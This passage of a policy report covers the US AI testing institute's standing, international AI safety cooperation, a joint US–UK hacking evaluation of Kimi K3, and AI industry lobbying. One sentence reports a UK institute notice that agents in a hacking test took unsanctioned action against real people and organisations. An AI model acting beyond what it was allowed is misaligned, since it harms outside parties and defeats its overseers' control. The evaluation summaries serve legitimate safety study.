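The institute became CAISSI in the autumn, after Trump's order on the term "super intelligence". Lutnick had changed its mission when he renamed it in 2025, but this time its duties stayed much the same, judging by the list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, saw the new vocabulary as part of an effort to improve AI's image.

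A change in who the institute answers to could matter more. On 8 November, the Associated Press (AP) reported that institute officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that the AP did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

The institute is still formally part of NIST. Because White House direction is informal, there may be no document for Congress to request, and it would be hard to establish who had told the institute to do what. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or bury findings that the technology industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money.

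The institute could use the money. It usually gets $10 million a year, and Transformer counted another $10 million over two years from a government fund for modernising technology. It has roughly 30 staff, about as many as in January 2025, but now has agreements with five developers instead of two.

### Secrecy or weakness

The White House had a reasonable argument for moving some testing to the security agencies. A model that can hack into a bank is useful to spies as well as criminals, and a Semafor columnist noted that a government would want to keep such findings private. NIST writes public standards, so it is not an obvious place to keep secret hacking tests, and it gives the institute the lead only on "unclassified evaluations".

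Concern about publishing secrets explains why Trump gave the NSA the classified benchmark, but little else. Burns's career was public knowledge, and the deleted announcement described agreements that news outlets had already reported. The concern was also a poor reason to keep the institute's staff out of meetings inside the government.

The reports that followed the halt fit the secrecy explanation even less well. The institute went back to publishing how well Chinese models could hack, the subject with the strongest case for secrecy. Its summary of GLM-5.2 did not include the propaganda results, which would be of little use to an attacker.

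It was also unclear whether the security agencies were better equipped than the institute. Gold reported that some officials considered the institute the only body with the right staff and thought the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. CISA, which shares responsibility for the new scheme, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy organization.

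The institute's weak legal position explains more of what happened. Because it had no statute of its own, officials could drop its director, take down its announcements and silence its staff without a vote in Congress or a public hearing.

A statute alone might not have kept the White House from directing the institute. NIST has a statute and a Senate-confirmed director, yet the White House still gave instructions to part of the agency. Several bills would write the institute's existence into law, but to protect it, Congress would also need to add specific safeguards, such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish.

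Weakness explains why officials were able to do these things, but not their motives, which probably differed from case to case. Hostility to Anthropic seems to have been the deciding factor in Burns's removal. In June, rivalry may have mattered as well as secrecy, since the Journal described Trump's order as a win for Bessent and for Cairncross, who had helped to halt the reports.

### What independence would have changed

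If Congress had made the institute's director hard for the White House to remove and required the institute to publish a summary of every evaluation, Burns would probably have kept his job. The public might also have seen the institute's findings on Fable 5 around the time Lutnick restricted it.

Lutnick could still have sent his letter, because the export power belonged to Commerce. But with published findings, outsiders could have compared his decision with the government's own technical evidence, instead of relying mostly on Anthropic's description of the problem. Such findings would also help answer questions the Cato Institute (2026) raised about the August framework, such as how people would know that a model was under control.

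Independence could have reduced the institute's access to unreleased models, which developers provide voluntarily. A company that expected a bad report just before a launch could refuse. Much of the institute's most detailed work on American products in 2025 depended on confidentiality. The NSA might also share less with a body that had its own right to publish. That would hurt some of the most useful testing, such as checking whether a model contains classified information and might leak it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Gold that this was difficult for anyone but the government to do.

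It could also have made the institute slower, because giving a company time to read and dispute a report might take weeks. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, and an institute outside the president's circle might have had even less say in a decision made that fast.

Britain's institute has stayed close to political leaders and kept its technical reputation. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and it has no regulatory powers. Transformer noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their newest models listed several flaws found by the British testers and none found by the American institute. Money probably explains some of the difference, since the British institute has almost six times the American institute's funding and more than three times its staff.

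Congress could avoid some of these drawbacks with a narrower rule, requiring the institute to publish a summary a few months after a model's release, once the developer has had time to fix the flaws. Companies would have less reason to withhold their models, and the NSA could keep its classified tests secret. Such a summary would have come too late to inform the decision on Fable 5, but the public could have used it to judge that decision afterwards.

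## International cooperation on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

The institute's closest foreign partner is its British counterpart. In July 2026 the two published a joint test of a Chinese model's hacking ability, although Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and Vice President Vance had refused to sign an international declaration on AI. The testing could continue because it had never needed a president's signature. Other kinds of cooperation depend more on the White House:

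| Form of cooperation | Example | Who decides whether the United States takes part | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | The president, or officials acting for him, each time | Mixed: the US has signed some and refused others |
| Memoranda between institutes | US–British agreement, April 2024 | Commerce officials | NIST still listed an agreement with the British institute in March 2026 |
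| Joint tests | OpenAI's o1, 2024; Kimi K3, 2026 | The institute, if it has staff and access to the model | Continued |
| Shared methods and warnings | Guidance on testing, July 2026 | The institute | Continued |

None of these is a treaty, so the Senate has never had to vote on them. The White House can stop the work in the last three rows by instructing Commerce, as it did in 2026 when it told the institute to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

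Biden's AI order also required the State and Commerce departments to work with allies on AI safety and standards. Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order, but both departments could continue the work under their existing powers.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed its declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

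The second summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates made voluntary safety commitments there, according to TVC News, a Nigerian broadcaster. Ten countries and the European Union (EU) also signed a statement of intent to support and link national safety institutes.

The AI safety institutes launched their International Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, sixteen days after Trump won the election. Its members came from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission, according to the mission statement in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from Canada's industry department (ISED). The American institute was the first chair.

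The Network has run three joint testing exercises, mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries would get the same results:

- In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how they ran the same test could change the score.
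- Singapore and Japan led the second, which tested two models' safeguards in ten languages. The safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English.
- The third, in mid-2025, tested agents for fraud, data leaks and hacking. Singapore and Britain led the work. Testers found that they had to read the record of each step an agent took, because an agent can do something dangerous on the way to a harmless result.

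The United States helped lead only the exercise that took place under Biden.

### Paris, February 2025

At the Seoul summit, governments and companies had agreed to use the next summit to define red lines, levels of risk at which countries would have to act. They did not do this at the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The host, President Emmanuel Macron, used the summit to announce €109 billion in private investment in French AI. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats had to hire hotel rooms elsewhere in the city, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

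The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed the declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. ThePrint quoted the signatories as wanting AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

Speaking for the United States, Vance argued that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", according to Deccan Herald. He criticised European rules that burden American technology companies and warned governments against buying cheap technology from authoritarian states. He also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules that would hurt smaller competitors, a concern he already had as a candidate. He said AI would make workers more productive and "will never replace human beings", according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive,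 open' approach to AI*.

Vance's speech is a better argument against the EU's binding AI law than against the declaration, which would not have regulated anyone. He could reply that governments often agree on broad principles first and cite them later to justify laws.

The British government objected for almost the opposite reason, saying the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security. The two refusals therefore do not show that the governments were united against safety work.

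The new American administration was only one cause of the change in Paris. According to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, the organisers had already renamed the event from a "safety" summit to an "action" summit, with more emphasis on adopting AI. France had planned most of this while Biden was still president.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or free speech. Almost four months later, Lutnick similarly narrowed the American institute's mission.

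### The Network without "safety" in its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten members stayed, including the United States.

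The new name describes the work fairly well. In San Diego, members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before they design it, report how uncertain the results are, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists the questions they left open, including how much testers should publish about dangerous abilities.

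The members planned to continue the discussion at the next summit, in Delhi in February 2026. The United States and more than 80 other countries, including China, signed a declaration there that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. But Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the administration rejected global governance of AI. The administration was evidently willing to sign a declaration when it liked the contents and didn't expect it to lead to international regulation.

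In July 2026 the Network met again in Seoul and finished its first guidance for outside organisations that test models. The guidance covers how to score answers, how to get a model to perform at its best, and test settings such as the number of attempts allowed and the tools provided. If one institute gives a model a single attempt at a hacking task and another gives the same model ten attempts and better tools, the second will probably report a more dangerous model.

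UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as building on existing publications, "most notably" a NIST document on evaluations. American methods thus shaped the Network's work even after Britain took over its coordination.

Members also published their own proposals. Canada's institute argued that testers should be as open as possible about how they work but withhold details such as jailbreak methods and weapons data. Senator Budd had asked the White House for something similar a few weeks earlier, when he objected to the halt on the American institute's reports.

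Sharing warnings is simpler, because an institute only has to publish them. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed in a notice that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Other institutes that test agents could use this information to check their own precautions without an agreement between governments.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

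The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download the model by 27 July. The American and British institutes published their assessment of it on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Once people can download a model, its developer cannot take it back or force them to keep its safeguards.

The institutes ran two main tests (CAISI, 2026). One is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and is scored on how far it gets. The most serious outcome is "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

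The second test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (China) | Strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | Not stated | 20 on average |
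| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model at hacking the month before. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

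The institutes noted that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also restricted which tests they could run, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. They switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the table compares abilities and does not show what an ordinary user could get from each model.

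The test is good evidence that technical cooperation survived the political break. Two institutes ran difficult experiments together and published within a week of the model's release. They did so about six weeks after the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models and news broke that the White House had halted the American institute's reports.

But it was also politically easy. Both governments worry about Chinese hacking, and no American company stood to lose from the results. A report on a new American model would have been a harder test. The two institutes have not published one together since their report on o1 in December 2024. They have tested American models since then, but the developers, rather than the institutes, have described the results.

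The British side is most vulnerable on access. As written, Lutnick's June letter covered all foreign nationals, including British government testers. A later letter could do the same during a test, and neither the Network nor a memorandum between institutes could prevent it.

### Are partners hedging?

Many commentators argue that sudden changes in American policy push allies to reduce their dependence on American AI. Cameron Kerry wrote that the June letter undermined Trump's own plan to export American technology. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (2026), he noted other countries' growing frustration with American companies and the US government. Semafor reported that the restriction had united European leaders in calling for their own frontier models.

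The dates of what officials actually did support a weaker claim:

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2026 | European Commission | Proposed laws to expand European chip production, data centres and AI |
| 8 June | German National Security Council | Decided to found an AI safety and security institute |
| **12 June** | **US Commerce Department** | **Ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two newest models** |
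| 17 June | President Macron | Promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation failed |

The letter cannot have caused the first two decisions, which came before it. When the Commission published its package, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids, according to Fortune (2026). She was already worried about dependence, and had reason to be under either president. In January 2025, Biden's officials had capped the number of AI chips that Poland, an EU member, could buy.

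Germany's decision to set up an institute had even less to do with a break from the United States. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, traced it to the statement of intent Germany signed in Seoul in 2024. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger modelled the institute on Britain's, DPA reported in *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). A core unit, drawing on the country's cybersecurity and network regulators, was reportedly at work by early August. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August, with Berlin as its first location and no regulatory powers of its own.

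Germany's new institute will want more cooperation with foreign partners. Pralle and colleagues warned that until the institute is fully built, Germany will depend substantially on what foreign institutes choose to share. They also thought it might struggle to get access to models before release, and cited reports of similar difficulties at the British institute. Developers might hesitate to give confidential information to a body so close to two regulators.

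Macron's response is the clearest official evidence of hedging, because he wanted both a domestic alternative and more American AI. At the G7 summit in Evian, he called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He presented the extra funding for French AI as insurance. He also asked Trump not to keep the best models at home, and Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that he led talks on giving "trusted partners" access to them.

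Other reactions came from politicians who could not carry out their own proposals. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) named Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those calling for European independence in AI. In Germany, the opposition Greens cited the restriction in the Bundestag motion *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*. These reactions show that parties that agree on little else had come to find the subject useful in domestic politics, but none of them committed a government to spend money.

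The idea of building an alternative also predated the letter. In November 2025, two officials of the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, joined researchers in urging mid-sized economies to develop frontier AI together. The forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025) quoted their warning that countries without their own models or chips would have to choose "between dependence and weakness".

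Europe is a long way from having an alternative to American models. The Commission's package aims to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years. It also aims for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but much of that money does not exist yet. Until Europe has an alternative, a European bank that gives up American models will probably have to accept weaker ones.

China offers another option, especially to poorer countries. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and promised to cooperate with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) noted that many saw the organization as a rival to American-led efforts. A country that could lose access to American models overnight has more reason to consider China's offer, but Xi's promise is not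 evidence that America's partners are leaving.

The United States and some of its partners have also moved closer. In November 2026 it agreed with eight other governments to protect AI technologies and supply chains from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

The evidence fits a modest version of the claim. European governments were already trying to depend less on American technology, and the letter gave them a vivid example of the danger. They worried about the American government's power to cut off their access, which Biden and Trump had both used or threatened to use through export controls. Trump would have had that power whether or not he revoked Biden's AI order.

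### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. By the next day, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government.

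In the Canadian version, the signatories called for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée, the French president's office, added "verification" to that list in its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories made several fairly specific promises:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for testing frontier models, covering hacking, weapons and loss of human control. They want the International Network to help make results comparable.
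- They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public collection of testing tools and results.
- Developers will build ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will give whistleblowers confidential ways to report serious risks.

Developers will also support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of room to refuse. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. Governments and companies had promised at Seoul to define such limits by February 2025.

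The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities. This promise could matter in Europe, where the EU's AI Act is binding. It requires less of OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States, because federal standards for frontier models are voluntary. Both companies had already signed Trump's accord in September, along with Google and Meta, so American companies' willingness to make voluntary promises depended partly on who requested them and what they contained.

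Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets. Google and Meta would then have a strong commercial reason to sign. But the declaration contains no such condition, and a government would need a law or a trade rule to impose one.

The institute can still take part in the technical work despite the American refusal to sign. It belongs to the Network that the signatories want to use, and the Network's guidance already includes the institute's methods. But the United States has not promised to publish its findings, the commitment that would have changed the institute's practice most.

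### The request for a global framework

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a broader, multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework", with common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent oversight of advanced models. NIST's framework has the same name but includes no outside oversight.

News reports differed on how much UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted done, and by when. He asked countries to "begin discussions", according to a UN report carried by allAfrica (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he urged them to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should include common minimum standards for frontier systems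 and shared ways of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were falling behind AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The Network's ten members can agree on how to score a hacking test more easily than the whole UN can, but most countries do not belong to it.

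Small countries also want different things from a framework. In Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and she wanted this to be a condition of buying them. The American government had cut off foreign customers from two models in June without asking their governments, whereas Mottley wanted the power to cut off models to belong to the customers' governments.

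The main obstacle is that Guterres needs the cooperation of the countries with the strongest AI developers. He said that two countries and a few companies held most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so even if governments accept his one-year deadline, his successor will have to persuade an American administration that has said it rejects global governance of AI.

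## Industry lobbying and the decisions it aimed at

Many of the companies that signed the Paris Call and Trump's accord also pay lobbyists to influence the rules that might bind them. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). This spending shows how hard companies tried to influence policy, but it doesn't show which decisions they changed.

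### A test for influence

Lobbying probably changed a decision if four things are true:

1. A company, or someone speaking for it, made a specific request, either publicly or according to well-sourced reports.
2. It could reach the person who made the decision.
3. The decision then changed in the way it had asked for.
4. Nothing else explains the change better, such as the president's own views, pressure from voters or talks with another country.

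The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Marc Andreessen, for example, discussed AI with Trump over dinner before the 2024 election, and Trump later cancelled the AI order that Andreessen had criticised. But Trump cancelled 77 other Biden documents at the same time, so he would probably have cancelled this one without the dinner.

### Letters to Congress and ideas for the Action Plan

In 2024, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others publicly asked Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law. The companies had plenty of access, but Congress did not act, so the attempt fails the third condition. The request is still good evidence that much of the industry did not want to abolish government testing. Testing by the institute was voluntary and could not block a release, which suited companies well.

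In early 2025 the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 responses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published theirs that March:

| Request | Who made it | What the July 2025 plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding |
| Protect training on copyrighted material | OpenAI, Google | Nothing, though Trump spoke in favour of it at the launch |
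| Keep the institute and its security testing | Anthropic | Gave the institute more testing work |
| Speed up power supply and permits for data centres | All three | Adopted |

Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, so companies did not need to persuade him about power supply. With 10,000 responses, almost any plan would have matched at least one request.

Anthropic defended the institute in March 2025, when reporters expected officials to gut it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept it in June. But Lutnick had already praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing in January, so Anthropic may have helped to confirm a view he already held.

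OpenAI and Google got something closer to their request on state laws in December 2025, when Trump signed an order limiting state AI regulation. A critic quoted by Raw Story described the order as "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants".

### Nvidia's campaign against the Diffusion Rule

As soon as Biden's officials announced the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Nvidia argued that limiting sales to most of the world would slow innovation and weaken American leadership. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House at the end of that month. Nvidia spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, 388% more than in the same period of 2024, according to Issue One's *As Washington debates major tech and AI policy changes*. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule.

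Nvidia's campaign therefore meets the first three conditions, but there were other reasons for the decision. Microsoft and Oracle had also objected to the rule. On the day of the announcement, Trump was in Saudi Arabia promoting deals that would send large numbers of American chips to the Gulf, which conflicted with the rule's country caps. His officials also disliked complicated Biden-era regulations. Nvidia's campaign probably helped, but nobody can separate its effect from these other pressures.

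Anthropic asked for the opposite. It wanted the government to keep the rule and tighten parts of it, and it lost.

The reversal on the H20 chip is stronger evidence of industry influence. Officials restricted sales to China in April 2025 and promised Nvidia licences in July, after Huang had lobbied for them. The same administration made both decisions, so a general dislike of regulation cannot explain the change. Trade talks might explain it, because Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal on Chinese rare earths.

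### The signing that Trump cancelled

The best-documented episode is the cancelled signing of 21 May 2026. Officials had spent weeks negotiating an order on testing AI models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). On 20 May, the White House asked leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to attend an Oval Office ceremony the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the event about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

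David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March but still attended briefings on the order. Officials thought he would support it. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, reported for Politico that he began to object on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included", a White House official told them. He reportedly made three arguments:

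- Companies were already cooperating with the government.
- Reviews before release would slow American developers down and help China.
- A later administration could make the voluntary scheme compulsory.

Accounts differ on whether Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also helped stop the order. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* named both men among those who persuaded the White House, and The Washington Post reported that they had called Trump. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk replied that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign", and Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's call. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) put all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. That window is too wide to show whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to him before or after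 he decided.

Both men run companies that develop advanced models, so they had reason both to oppose the order and to deny having stopped it. The evidence against Sacks is stronger because several people described his call, though all spoke anonymously.

Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios' sources said he "just hates regulation". Four people told Cai and colleagues that attendance was also a problem, because several chief executives could not come at short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send less senior people.

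### How the order came back

Twelve days later, Trump signed an order after all. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross had revived it, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that models were becoming too powerful for the White House to delay indefinitely. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough companies accepted a 30-day review.

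He was also under pressure from his own supporters. In the week of the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to require government testing and approval of powerful models before their release. The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured testing models before release.

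Politico published a leaked copy of the May draft, so outsiders can check what the delay changed. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, and the lobbying firm BGR (2026) both compared the two texts:

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before the developer gives the model to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
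| Clause ruling out a mandatory licence | Included | Included |
| Who decides which models count | The NSA | The NSA |
| Commerce's role | Officials consult NIST's director | Officials consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director |

A source told Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit and the voluntary framework. He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had also pushed for the clause against licensing. But the leaked draft was already voluntary and contained that clause, so Sacks did not win those points by stopping the signing. He may have won them earlier, while officials were writing the draft.

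The delay shortened the review to 30 days, a compromise that went most of the way towards the 14 days industry officials had requested. This episode comes closest to meeting all four conditions, although Trump's own views remain a plausible partial explanation.

Sean Cooksey, who works for the lobbying firm BGR and used to be Vice President Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". He is hardly a neutral judge, but the comparison of the texts supports him.

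Industry officials may have had a bigger success before the draft leaked. According to one of Politico's sources, they had asked for the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The version that officials described to companies on 19 May gave the NSA the final say on which models to cover. The intelligence agencies also wanted this role, so the lobbying may not have caused the decision. The decision moved authority away from the institute that many of the same companies had defended in 2024.

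How much the industry gained depends on what the alternative was. Among the reactions Lennett collected, Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute saw it as a win for the "military-industrial complex". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argued that the order was unlikely to change much in practice, since most major developers had already agreed to let the safety institute test their models.

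Frazier and Rozenshtein were more worried about how Trump had made the decision. They argued that without a settled process, officials would get access to models through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. Frazier had a stake in the idea because he had earlier proposed a similar review period with Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. Their warning about improvised decisions was sound, but signing the order did not solve the problem. Ten days later, Commerce restricted Anthropic's newest models through a private letter.

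### What companies spent on lobbying

The developers that spend the most on lobbying are large technology companies with many interests besides AI. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It was still the biggest spender in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, as Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reported. Spending by specialised AI companies is smaller but has grown much faster:

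| Company | Earlier spending | Later spending |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About $330,000, first half of 2024 | $1.6 million, first half of 2025 |
| OpenAI | About $830,000, first half of 2024 | About $2.2 million, first half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | $360,000, first quarter of 2025 | $1.6 million, first quarter of 2026 |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | About $14.8 million, 2024 | $16.6 million, 2025 |
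| Microsoft | About $10.3 million, 2024 | $10.1 million, 2025 |

The 2024 figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Issue One and Raw Story reported. OpenAI's 2026 figure is the sum of its first-quarter spending and an estimate for its second quarter. The estimate is based on the $3.17 million that OpenAI and Anthropic spent together, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

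Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in that second quarter lobbying on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) noted that the company had spent more in six months than in all of 2025. AI companies' spending rose again in the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) connected the increase with criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

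Federal disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so these figures cannot show how much anyone paid to influence a particular decision. Meta's total also covers matters such as children's safety and competition law.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Donors also tried to change who would make the decisions, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

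Most of the money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit connected with Public First, on condition that the money is not spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

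| Race | What the networks spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Alex Bores. Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centres: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: about $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz. Public First: about $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
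| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: about $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. It got him out of the race but gained little on policy. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher rejected both companies in his victory speech and promised to regulate them.

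The two networks became more cautious after that race. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

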